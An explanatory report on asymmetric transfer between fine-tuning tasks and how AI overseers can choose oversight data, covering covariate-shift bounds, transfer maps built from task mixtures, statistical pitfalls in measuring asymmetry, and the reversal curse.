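# One-way transfer in AI training and the choice of oversight data

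## What one-way transfer is and why an overseer should care

One-way transfer occurs when training a machine learning model on one kind of data improves it on a second kind, but training it on the second kind does little for the first or makes it worse. For example, training a language model to define the terms in a set of scientific papers can make it better at questions that combine several facts from those papers, while training it on the combined questions makes its definitions slightly worse. This matters for oversight because people who train AI systems can check only part of what the systems do, and they have to choose which part.

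The overseer is the people, or the tools they trust, that supply or check a model's training signal. One such tool is a program that runs code against a set of tests. Oversight data are the examples for which the overseer gives labels, ratings or demonstrations, and on which the model then trains. These data are easy to get for some tasks, hard for others, and impossible for a few. A teacher can mark a sum in seconds, but a panel of experts may take weeks to judge a research plan and may still get it wrong. Users will bring both kinds of task to the same model.

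*GENIES* (2023), an early statement of the problem, compares a request for a healthy grocery list, which almost anyone can judge, with a request for sweeping advances in AI safety research, which hardly anyone can. The hope is that a reward model (a model whose scores are used to train another) could train on grocery lists and still judge research well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers the same approach for AI agents that do safety research themselves. Some of that research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so approval stops being a sign of correctness and more human feedback does not help. One possible solution is to train the agent on an easier "training proxy" and rely on the skill carrying over to the "true task". For example, an agent might practise predicting the results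 of existing honesty tests, and then have to design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also improve performance on uncheckable ones, as some people expect. Models write well even though good writing has no crisp definition, but people can tell good writing from bad, so training could reward it directly. That success is therefore weak evidence about tasks where people can't tell good work from bad. If nobody can grade the true task, nobody can directly measure whether training on a checkable proxy worked.

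### The terms

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised training, each prompt comes with a good answer, and training makes that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more probable.

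The source is the kind of data the model trains on, and the target is the kind of data on which someone measures the effect. Transfer is the change in performance on the target that training on the source causes:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B without that training)

Measured transfer can be negative. Directional asymmetry means that transfer from A to B differs from transfer from B to A by more than noise and measurement differences can explain. Measurement alone can make transfer look asymmetric because a test on which the model already scores 98% leaves little room for a gain from any source.

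Coverage is how much of the behaviour an overseer cares about improves as a result of the training data. Suppose an overseer cares equally about ten kinds of task, labels data for two of them, and finds after training that six have improved. Coverage is then six in ten, and four of those six improved without any labelled data of their own. An overseer with a fixed budget wants to label the two kinds that improve the most others. Because transfer is directionally asymmetric, a measure of resemblance between tasks, which is the same in both directions, cannot identify those two.

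### A wide distribution that contains a narrow one

The simplest reason for one-way transfer needs no facts about neural networks. Let A be all the questions that customers send to a bank, and let B be the questions about mortgages, which make up a tenth of them. So A puts 90% of its cases in region 1 (everything else) and 10% in region 2 (mortgages), while B lies wholly in region 2. Assume that the mortgage questions in A are of the same sort as those in B, and that the right answer to a question does not depend on which pile it came from. Write e₁ and e₂ for the model's error rates in the two regions. Then:

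error on A = 0.9 e₁ + 0.1 e₂

error on B = e₂

Since 0.9 e₁ cannot be negative, e₂ is at most ten times the error on A. A model with 1% error on A therefore has at most 10% error on B, and reaches 10% only if all its mistakes are about mortgages. But a model with no errors on B may still be wrong on up to 90% of what customers ask, because when e₂ is zero the error on A is 0.9 e₁, and e₁ can be as high as 1.

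Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, derive the general rule. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the densities of source and target, that is, how often each produces the case x, and let L(x) be 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. The target error is the average of L over the target. Multiplying and dividing by the source density turns it into an average over the source:

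error on target = ∫ L(x) p_T(x) dx = ∫ L(x) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · p_S(x) dx ≤ w · (error on source)

Here w is the largest value of the ratio p_T/p_S. From A to B, the ratio is 1/0.1 in the mortgage region and zero elsewhere, so w is 10. From B to A, the ratio in region 1 is 0.9 divided by zero, so no finite w exists and the guarantee no longer applies. The rule applies only if every case that can occur in the target can also occur in the source.

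Even in the favourable direction, wide training gives only a weak guarantee for a rare slice of the data. At 10% error on A, the bound for B reaches 100% and rules out nothing. To be sure of at most 1% error on mortgages, the bank would have to bring its overall error down to 0.1%.

A worse difficulty for overseers is that the data they can label reliably are usually narrow, while the model is used on a wide range of inputs. The density-ratio rule offers a guarantee for transfer from wide data to narrow data, but overseers need one for transfer from narrow to wide.

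Resting everything on the ratio of densities is also too crude, because it takes no account of what the learner can and cannot represent. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, define a finer measure that still depends on direction. Call a rule's excess error the amount by which it does worse than the best rule available to the learner. The transfer exponent from source to target is the smallest number ρ for which, with some constant C, every available rule satisfies

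C · (excess error on source) ≥ (excess error on target)^ρ

With ρ = 1 the two errors are proportional, as in the bank example, where C is 10. With ρ = 2 and C = 1, an excess error of 1% on the source allows 10% on the target, and getting the target down to 1% requires 0.01% on the source. According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), n source examples are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target examples, so at ρ = 2, ten thousand source examples are worth about a hundred target examples.

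An example in Hanneke and Kpotufe shows that transfer can be asymmetric even when both distributions cover the same cases. A learner has to find a cut-off on a line, such as the temperature above which an alarm should ring. One data set spreads its readings evenly, while the other covers the same range but has few readings just above the cut-off. If the learner sets the cut-off too high by a distance t, the error is proportional to t on the even data and to t^γ on the thinned data, where γ is greater than 1 and increases as the readings become thinner. With γ = 2, halving t halves the error on the even data and quarters it on the thinned data, so a small misplacement causes very little error on the thinned data. The transfer exponent is γ from the thinned data to the even data and 1 in the other direction. The even data is the better source because it has plenty of cases where wrong rules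 and right rules disagree.

The same framework allows perfect transfer between data sets with no cases in common. If a learner can draw only straight boundaries through a fixed centre, it can learn the same boundary from points close to the centre as from points far from it, even though the density ratio between the two sets is undefined. A learner's prior assumptions can therefore let it generalise between regions that the data don't connect, and a pretrained language model starts with many such assumptions.

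### What a pretrained model changes

The 90% error in the bank example is a worst case, for a learner that knows nothing about region 1 except what it can learn from region 2. A pretrained model has already read about current accounts, cards and fraud, so training on mortgage questions may be enough to make it answer questions on those topics too in the way the bank wants. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) found that pretraining in effect multiplies the fine-tuning data. It too treats the closeness of two distributions as depending on the direction of transfer.

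*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a capability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. Elicitation can need very little data. If a model considers 1,024 rules for a task equally likely, and a single labelled example fits only one of them, that example removes ten bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the label is only a yes or no. The paper's illustration is the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all true responses. One example shows which kind of response the questioner wants, for this sum and every other.

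Teaching behaves more like the bank example. If a rule applies only in one region, and learning it lowers the loss there by some amount, the average loss over the whole distribution falls by that amount times the region's share. Mortgage training that taught only mortgages would lower the average loss across all the bank's questions by a tenth as much as it lowered the loss on mortgage questions. When a task depends on many separate pieces of knowledge, the learner needs an example of each. With 100 equally common pieces drawn at random, that takes about 519 examples on average. Donoway and colleagues stress that these are toy models, and real training mixes the two cases. Before training, an overseer may be unable to tell a latent capability from an absent one, since the model fails the test either way.

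In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of narrow data with a wide effect. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on a single prealgebra problem, and its average score across subjects including physics and engineering rose from 6.4% to 29.2%. Its biology score rose from 5.1% to 51.7%, although the problem contains no biology. Training on the full MATH collection of about 8,000 problems raised the average to only 19.5%. They tried seven natural problems, one from each branch of school mathematics, and training on any one of them gave an average of at least 23.8%.

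The training probably elicited knowledge the model already had, since one problem is unlikely to have taught it biology. Another result also suggests this. Putting the same problem in the prompt as an example, with no training, raised the average to 19.4%, achieving more than half of the gain from training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers some theory for why elicitation should depend on the starting model. It argues that later training succeeds when the pretrained model already gives enough probability to good answers, a quantity it calls "coverage", in a different sense from the one defined above.

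An overseer can use the worst-case rule to determine when transfer is guaranteed. Without a guarantee, transfer may still be large, but only an experiment can establish that.

### Other causes of asymmetry

A training objective may give a model practice in only one direction. A model that learns to predict the next word from text with A before B gets practice at producing B from A, but none at producing A from B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that a model trained on "A is B" fails questions that need "B is A", and this one-way practice is a likely reason.

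One skill may contain another. For example, answering a spoken question requires making out the words, but transcribing it does not require answering it. In *Learning from Distribution* (2026), training a speech model only on question answering improved both its answers and its transcripts, while standard training only on transcription improved the transcripts but severely damaged the answers. Containment cannot fully explain these results, because transcription training improved the answers too when it gave credit for a range of plausible outputs and not just one reference transcript.

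Finally, the data may bring out a general disposition or only a habit limited to certain settings. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, extra training on documents about AI behaviour improved a model's conduct in chat tests, whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. In agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks, its conduct was indistinguishable from the baseline.

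### Three patterns that are easy to confuse

Showing true one-way transfer requires measuring how each task affects the other and finding a difference between the two effects. Siboni and Rostami (2026) measured both directions in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*. They generated eight types of task from 110 papers on motor control and fine-tuned models on mixtures of 6,000 examples, always leaving out the target task. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, replacing an average source task with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, by 5.3 percentage points (pp). Adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 pp.

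Transfer differed by direction in 14 of the 28 task pairs. Only 3 pairs showed clear help in one direction and clear harm in the other. In the most lopsided pair, both effects were positive. Training on multi-hop questions raised accuracy on causal explanations by 10.7 pp relative to an average source, and training on causal explanations raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 2.6 pp. An automatic rule graded the open answers by their similarity to model-written references, so these effects are changes in that score. Transfer between languages can also differ by direction. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) reports consistently negative transfer into English from four partner languages, unlike transfer in the other direction.

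Transfer that fails in both directions is different from one-way transfer, but the two can look the same if only one direction is tested. The reversal curse is the standard example. Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts that gave the name first, then asked for the name. They also trained models on facts that gave the description first, then asked for the description. Accuracy was at or near zero both times. Training on each order works for questions in that order, but neither transfers to the other. An overseer who mistook this for one-way transfer would look for the better order to train on, when the training data need both.

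It is also very common for a study to test only one direction. Work on easy-to-hard generalization trains on easy tasks and tests on hard ones, because it aims to solve the problem of hard tasks that lack labels. For instance, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity using labelled number comparisons. They tested it on harder material, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, but did not run the reverse. Li and colleagues also tested only one direction with their single mathematics problem, since they did not train on one biology question and test on mathematics. A gain in such an experiment is evidence that training transfers from source to target, but not that the transfer is asymmetric.

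The lack of transfer from B to A may not matter to an overseer who can label only A, as long as training on A improves performance on B. It starts to matter when the overseer can get labels for either kind of data and must choose between them, or plans to train on both, since adding B may undo part of what training on A achieved.

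## Measuring transfer in both directions

An overseer who could label either of two kinds of data needs to know how training on each would affect performance on the other. A transfer map is a table of these estimated effects, with a row for every source and a column for every target. A negative entry means harm. The effect of A on B and the effect of B on A have separate cells, so the table can show an asymmetry that a single score for the pair could not. *TaskWeb* (2023), an early map of this kind, covered 22 language tasks.

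### The procedure

The overseer first lists the sources they could label and the targets they care about. The lists need to overlap, because the overseer can test a pair for asymmetry only if each member serves once as source and once as target. The overseer then fixes the training budget (the number of examples, the number of passes through them and the training settings) and scores the model on every target before any fine-tuning. These scores are the baseline they subtract to calculate transfer. Next, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each source and score every copy on every target. Finally, they repeat the runs with several random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

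In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) followed most of these steps with a small Llama model, using 10,000 training examples from each dataset. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 9.78% on school mathematics problems and 21.55% on programming tasks. Training on code raised the mathematics score to 19.18%, a gain of 9.40 pp, while training on mathematics lowered the code score by 1.05 pp. With 2,000 test items and a score near 21%, item sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.9 pp, so the true effect of mathematics training on the code score could easily be zero.

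Training on one source at a time is the simplest design. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) used it across 11 languages and four benchmarks. The alternative is to train on mixtures of sources. Mixtures are closer to practice, since overseers rarely train on only one kind of data, and each run gives information about several sources. The mixtures must exclude the target's own data, which would usually help the target more than any other source and obscure the other sources' effects.

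### What can fake an asymmetry

A target near its ceiling leaves little room for a gain, and it also misleadingly makes the result look like precise evidence of no effect. In simulations, *Robustness of statistical methods* found that as scores pile up at the top of a scale, the measured difference between two groups shrinks to zero and its confidence interval (the range of values the data leave plausible) narrows.

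The choice of scale matters even below the ceiling. Suppose training on A raises B from 30% to 40%, and training on B raises A from 98% to 99%. The first effect is ten times the second in percentage points, but the second removes half the errors on A while the first removes only a seventh of the errors on B. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that two factors can interact on one scale and add up on another. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that rescaling scores while preserving their order can remove a difference in size between effects that point the same way, but cannot make opposite effects point the same way. For an overseer, help in one direction and harm in the other is therefore better evidence of asymmetry than a large gain in one direction and a small gain in the other.

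Relative gains can cause the same problem. In *DataProphet*, Qi, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on each of 14 datasets, using 20,000 examples from each, and tested it on all 14. They divided each gain by the model's baseline score on the target dataset. Training on Open-Spatial, a set of questions about spatial relations, raised the score on DocVQA, a set of questions about documents, by 15.92%. Training on DocVQA raised the Open-Spatial score by 26.14%. These percentages are relative to different baselines, so if the model's baseline score on DocVQA was more than 1.64 times its baseline on Open-Spatial, training on Open-Spatial produced the larger gain in points. That is quite possible, since the model scored 76.9 on DocVQA and 37.9 on Open-Spatial after training on an equal mixture of all 14 datasets.

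Each effect can usefully be compared with the gain from the target's own training data. In the Llama experiment, training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 35.18 pp, while training on code raised the code score by only 7.83 pp. Training on code therefore raised the mathematics score by 27% of the gain from mathematics data, whereas training on mathematics lowered the code score by 13% of the gain from code data. The asymmetry remains when the effects are measured this way, although the code score was much harder to raise.

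Differences in difficulty can reverse the apparent direction of transfer. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on domain A that scores 90 on A and 75 on C, and a model trained on C that scores 70 on C and 85 on A. The model trained on A does better on both tests. But if each model's score on its own domain is the reference, C looks like the better source, because the score falls 15 points going from A to C and rises 15 going from C to A. This happens because C is the harder test. Across more than 14,000 domain shifts, Calderon and colleagues found that a move to a harder domain often explained a large drop. The remedy is to compare scores only on the same test, which is what subtracting a baseline does.

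Graders are another source of error. Many studies let a language model mark the answers, and such a grader may be reliable on one target and poor on another. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected reported score:

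expected reported score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) · θ + (1 − q₀)

The measured change is therefore the real change in θ multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the factor is 0.6, so a real gain of 10 pp shows up as 6 pp. If the other direction is scored with an exact answer key, an equal gain there shows up as the full 10 pp. Researchers can correct for this by having people mark a sample of the answers, estimating q₀ and q₁ from it, and solving the equation for θ. In one setting that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 human-marked answers bring the width of the confidence interval below 10 pp.

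This correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors before and after training, which may not hold if training changes the form of the answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and measured a 3.0 pp drop in commonsense accuracy, with a deficit in all 12 of the models they checked. This looked like negative transfer, but when they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, they measured a gain of 1.7 pp instead. More seeds would not have revealed the problem, because the format affected every run in the same way.

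Unequal training can also produce an asymmetry. With 6,000 examples of A and 600 of B, better transfer from A may reflect only the difference in quantity. The length of training matters too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a study of how traits pass between models through training data, compared both directions between 625 and 25,000 training steps. Most asymmetries kept their direction, and many grew, but for one pair of models the stronger direction switched somewhere between 6,250 and 12,500 steps. An asymmetry measured at one training length may not hold at another, so an overseer who plans a much longer run should check the important pairs again.

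Two datasets with equal numbers of examples can still differ in ways that affect transfer, such as label balance. Krishna and colleagues took a set of product reviews and raised the share of negative ones from about 20% to 50%. A model trained on the original reviews scored 77.15% on film reviews, and one trained on the rebalanced reviews scored 57.80%. The task was the same both times, but changing the label balance lowered transfer by about 19 percentage points. An asymmetry between two datasets may therefore come from how they were assembled, and may disappear with another dataset for the same task.

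Finally, a single seed can produce almost any of these patterns by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration of a Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, and obtained scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. To detect a difference Δ between two arms of an experiment at the 5% level with 90% power, they calculate that each arm needs about

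n = 2 · [(1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ]²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 seeds per arm, and 3.2 points needs about 40. The same formula applies roughly to an asymmetry, because the baseline involves no fine-tuning and each direction contributes one noisy run. Their σ is itself uncertain, since three runs put it anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7.

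The usual error bar on a benchmark score reflects only the choice of test items, so it does not cover noise between training seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a model trained at one seed seemed to change with the size of its training set, and the interval for one step excluded zero, but the effect vanished with three fresh seeds. Small sources need the most repeated runs. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was 1.59 pp with a fifth of the data and 0.73 pp with half, although each figure rests on only two seeds. With all the data, four seeds gave scores within a few tenths of a point of each other.

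### A transfer map from one body of text

When each source is a separate dataset, the sources differ in topic and style as well as in task. Siboni and Rostami reduced this problem by having GPT-5-mini write all eight of their task types from the same 110 papers. The types were definitions, causal explanations, multi-hop questions, critiques of a study's methods, filling in blanks, matching terms to definitions, and multiple choice with either one or several right answers. The training examples came from the 88 oldest papers, and the 14,618 test items came from the 22 newest. Different task types still drew on passages that only partly overlapped.

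Each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among its sources. In each of four groups of runs, Siboni and Rostami withheld two task types and combined the other six in mixtures of one to six sources, which gave 94 distinct mixtures across the groups. They fine-tuned both Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B, a model from a different developer, on every mixture. They repeated the design on Qwen3-32B with a second corpus of 951 abstracts on cancer immunotherapy, and ran a smaller version on four more Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Including the later tests, the study comprises 751 fine-tuning runs.

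For each withheld target T, they fitted an additive model:

accuracy on T = μ + Σ β(S→T) · z(S) + error

Here z(S) is 1 if the mixture includes source S and 0 if it does not, μ is a constant, and the sum runs over the seven possible sources. The coefficient β(S→T) is the change in accuracy on target T from adding S to the mixture. Because the budget is fixed, adding S also takes examples away from the other sources, so β is a net effect. Siboni and Rostami then subtract the mean of the seven coefficients for T from each coefficient. The centred values are the entries of their map, and each gives the change in accuracy when S replaces an average source.

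The pair of definitions and multi-hop questions shows how to read an entry. On Qwen3-32B, definitions have an effect of +5.27 pp on multi-hop questions (95% interval 3.55 to 6.84), and multi-hop questions have an effect of −1.24 pp on definitions (−1.68 to −0.75). These values are centred on the mean coefficient for each target, so a negative value could belong to a source that helps less than the others do. Adding the mean back shows whether a source helps or harms in absolute terms. The mean for definitions is −0.68, so the coefficient before centring is −1.24 − 0.68 = −1.92, and adding multi-hop questions to a mixture makes definitions worse. The mean for multi-hop questions is −0.17, which gives about +5.10, so definitions help multi-hop questions.

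To test for asymmetry, Siboni and Rostami computed an interval for the difference between the two directions. For this pair, the difference is 5.27 − (−1.24) = 6.51 pp, with an interval from 4.74 to 8.17. They obtained the intervals by bootstrapping, resampling the mixtures at random, with repeats, and refitting the model each time to see how much the estimates varied.

A claim of one-way transfer needs a test of the difference between the two effects. It isn't enough that one effect is significant and the other is not. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this error as very common, and *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* illustrates it with two invented drugs. Their effects are 25 and 10 seconds, each with a standard error of 10, so only the first is significant. But the difference is 15 seconds, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the drugs may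 be equally good. The same problem arises in the map, where multi-hop questions help multiple choice with several answers by 0.69 pp, with an interval that excludes zero, and the reverse effect is −0.09 pp, with an interval that includes zero. The interval on the difference runs from −0.72 to 2.25 pp, so the pair gives no good evidence of asymmetry.

Shuffling the table is also the wrong test because it checks whether the transfer map is more symmetric than random numbers, when the question is whether it is less symmetric than a symmetric map. A shuffle test rearranges the entries many times and counts how often chance produces a pattern as strong as the real one. Shuffling makes the two directions of each pair unrelated, so their correlation is about zero. In a perfectly symmetric map, measured without noise, it would be 1. The correlation in the actual map for Qwen3-32B is 0.304. We can't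 tell from the correlation alone whether the true effects are symmetric, since noise lowers it even when they are.

In this interval test, 14 of 28 pairs were asymmetric on Qwen3-32B and 13 on Mistral-24B. If all transfer were symmetric, about 1.4 of the 28 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral-24B met the stricter condition that the two effects have opposite signs and each effect's interval excludes zero.

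The ceiling problem affects some of the 14. The matching task sits near its ceiling, and causal explanations have an effect on it of only 0.05 pp, while matching has an effect of −2.72 pp on causal explanations. That pair counts as asymmetric, but matching had almost no room to move. Three more of the 14 pairs lie wholly among the short-answer tasks and have differences below 0.3 pp. The best evidence comes from the four tasks with open answers, which all had plenty of room to improve and which one rule scored. All six pairs among them were asymmetric on Qwen3-32B:

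| Task A | Task B | Effect of A on B (pp) | Effect of B on A (pp) | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal explanations | Multi-hop questions | +2.55 | +10.71 | −8.16 (−10.51 to −5.71) |
| Multi-hop questions | Definitions | −1.24 | +5.27 | −6.51 (−8.17 to −4.74) |
| Critiques | Multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 | −5.88 (−7.77 to −3.82) |
| Critiques | Causal explanations | −2.37 | +3.11 | −5.48 (−7.59 to −3.58) |
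| Causal explanations | Definitions | −2.25 | +2.49 | −4.73 (−6.77 to −2.61) |
| Critiques | Definitions | +0.69 | +2.33 | −1.64 (−2.66 to −0.55) |

Training on definitions transfers well to all three other tasks, but training on critiques transfers poorly to both kinds of reasoning question. Nobody knows why critiques interfere so badly with multi-hop questions. Reference answers for critiques and multi-hop questions are nearly the same length, and across the map, sources with longer answers do not consistently have larger or smaller effects.

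### Why task counts and similarity are poor guides

People who choose training data without such a map often follow one of two rules: include as many kinds of task as possible, or include those most like the target. The first rule relies on experiments in which accuracy rises with the number of tasks. Siboni and Rostami show that such experiments cannot separate a benefit of variety from the benefit of the average task. Let d be the number of sources in a mixture, and add a term γ · d to the additive model to represent a bonus for variety. Since d is just the sum of the z(S), any constant c can move from one part of the model to the other:

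Σ [β(S→T) + c] · z(S) + (γ − c) · d = Σ β(S→T) · z(S) + γ · d

Both sides give the same prediction for every possible mixture, so no data can determine γ. Saying that more tasks help is the same here as saying that the average task helps, and neither implies that each task helps. In runs on Qwen3-32B, accuracy on causal explanations rose from 21.3% with one source to 36.4% with six, while accuracy on definitions fell from 32.0% to 29.0%. On unseen mixtures, the particular sources included explained 77% of the variation in a target's accuracy, and the number of sources explained 11%.

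Similarity is the same in both directions and has no sign, so it can show that critiques resemble multi-hop questions but not whether critiques will help or harm. Siboni and Rostami built a selector that picked the sources whose questions and answers were closest to the target's in a standard numerical representation of meaning. When it picked five sources for multi-hop questions, it included critiques, the harmful source, on both models, and accuracy was 12.90 pp lower than with the map's choice on Qwen3-32B and 15.91 pp lower on Mistral-24B. When it picked three sources on Mistral-24B, it left out critiques but also definitions, the most helpful source, and accuracy was still 9.68 pp lower.

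Judging similarity by eye is also unreliable. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training on one set of questions about text in images gave a smaller relative gain on another such set (17.88%) than on GeomVerse, which they categorize as map questions (21.74%). They also devised a score that depends on the direction of transfer and needs no training runs. It multiplies similarity by the source's diversity and by how improbable the source's answers are under the model, then divides by how improbable the target's answers are. The score's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones, and the correlation fell to 0.49 without the two improbability terms. The score could quickly narrow a long list of sources, but it doesn't show where in the ranking sources start to do harm.

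### From the map to a training set

To choose a mixture for one target, Siboni and Rostami keep only the sources whose coefficients are positive before centring. They compared this mixture with an equal mixture of all seven other task types, and recorded the gain they expected before training on either. Over eight combinations of model, corpus and target, their predictions were off by an average of 2.31 percentage points. Predicting no difference between the mixtures, an easy baseline to beat, was off by 6.20 points. The best single prediction for all eight combinations, chosen after seeing the results, was still off by 4.80 points.

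On multi-hop questions, Qwen3-32B scored 20% before fine-tuning, 22% after training on all seven other types, and 34% after training on the four types that the map selected. Most of the predicted gain came from dropping critiques. The map did not help the same model on causal explanations. The expected gain was 2.64 pp, but the actual result was a loss of 0.90 pp, with an interval that includes zero.

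Much of the benefit probably comes from measuring transfer at all, and less from the additive model. A simpler selector ranked sources by how well a model did when trained on each one alone. On the main corpus, its choices scored within 2.73 percentage points of the map's for all three reasoning targets (causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques), on both Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B. Those comparisons used one run per mixture, so they cannot show which method is better.

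A reduced map from 24 runs takes only about 22 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised AI processor) at 32 billion parameters, compared with about 85 for all 94 mixtures. In a retrospective test on mixtures left out of the fit, selections based on 24 runs gained 4.83 percentage points, compared with 5.03 for the full set. Using fewer runs is riskier because the gain varies more between random subsets. Its standard deviation was 0.33 percentage points with 24 runs and 1.76 with eight.

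A map from one model may also work for others. The maps for Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B correlated at 0.88 across the entries for the three reasoning targets, excluding the near-ceiling matching task as a source. Selections from the Qwen3-32B map beat the equal mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller Qwen3 models, by 4.44 pp on average. An overseer can therefore reuse an existing map for a new model of similar type and devote the saved runs to confirming the map's largest entries.

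### Limits of the map

No person judged any answer in this study. An automatic rule marked an open answer correct if its similarity to the reference exceeded 0.85. Answers of several sentences get two chances to pass this rule, while a one-sentence answer to a one-sentence reference gets only one. For critiques on Mistral-24B, 94.4% of answers had more than one sentence after training on the equal mixture, compared with 0.2% after training on the selected mixture. The reported gain in this case was 8.56 percentage points, but among one-sentence answers it was −0.10 points. The two largest gains, both for multi-hop questions, were almost unchanged under the same restriction.

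The map agreed only weakly with the one from the cancer abstracts, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.55. On that corpus, only 9 of 28 pairs differed by direction, none met the strict condition of opposite signs, and the map's selections gave no improvement in the retrospective test. The second corpus had about a tenth of the test items and much less training text, so the weak agreement may come from noise, the subject or the amount of data. Until someone separates these causes, an overseer with a new body of data should measure its transfer separately.

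Mixtures selected for one target scored on average 2.40 percentage points below the equal mixture on the other tasks, so an overseer who wants wide coverage can't simply adopt the best mixture for the hardest target. The narrower mixtures also contain more examples from each source (1,500 with four sources, about 857 with seven), and the study does not separate the effect of this increase from the effect of choosing better sources.

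The additive model does not account for the order of the examples in a mixture. Siboni and Rostami trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same definitions and critiques in two blocks. Accuracy on multi-hop questions was 9.55 pp higher when the definitions came last than when they came first, and models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters showed effects of similar size. The prediction they had recorded in advance, that the better source belongs at the end, held for only one of the five pairs of sources in the main test. In another pair, definitions and multiple choice with several answers, putting the better source last lowered accuracy on causal explanations by 5.51 pp. The map therefore gives no general rule for ordering sources, and its entries apply to training sets whose sources are shuffled together.

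## Choosing the order in which facts and rules are stated

A training document has to put one thing before another, and the order can determine which questions a model will later be able to answer. Most language models learn by next-word prediction. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which is a word or part of one), and training raises the probability of the word that actually follows. Over a text of n words, training raises the sum

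log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each term is the log probability of one word given the words before it. For the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time", the sum includes the probability of the title given the name, but not the probability of the name given the title.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work out the consequence for a very simple one-layer model. Let Y(B,A) be the strength with which the word A supports B as the next word, and let every strength start at zero. Training on the text "A B" raises Y(B,A) until the model predicts B after A with near certainty, but it never changes Y(A,B). However long training lasts, the model gives A only the probability of a random guess after B, which is 1/V, where V is the number of words in its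 vocabulary. Large models have many layers and much prior knowledge, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do any better.

### How completely reversal fails

Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities, so that no model could have met the facts in pretraining. They wrote 30 facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first, and had each one paraphrased 30 times without changing its order. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models on all of them. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, had learned the name-first facts well enough to give the description for 50.0% of the names, but it gave the name for 0.0% of the descriptions. On the description-first facts it scored 96.7% in the trained order and 0.1% in reverse. (The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

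A model might have learned something about the reversed fact even if it can't produce the right answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability the model assigned to the correct name with the probability it assigned to a random name from the same data. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 with three seeds each and found no significant difference in any of the 12 comparisons.

Stating a sample of facts in both orders has not taught models to reverse the rest. Berglund and colleagues included 30 such facts in the same training data, and they did not help. A much larger sample also failed. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts and gave it both directions of all but 200. With ordinary next-word prediction, its accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was still close to zero.

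In the experiment closest to oversight, Berglund and colleagues turned 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", into instructions. They worded each instruction either as "Answer [question] with [answer]" or as "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", which express the same rule. They trained Llama models of three sizes on one wording or the other, along with worked examples for 1,000 of the pairs. For the remaining 100, the models saw only the instruction. When asked those questions, the models answered over 80% correctly after training on the question-first wording and under 7% after training on the answer-first wording, which is probably no better than chance.

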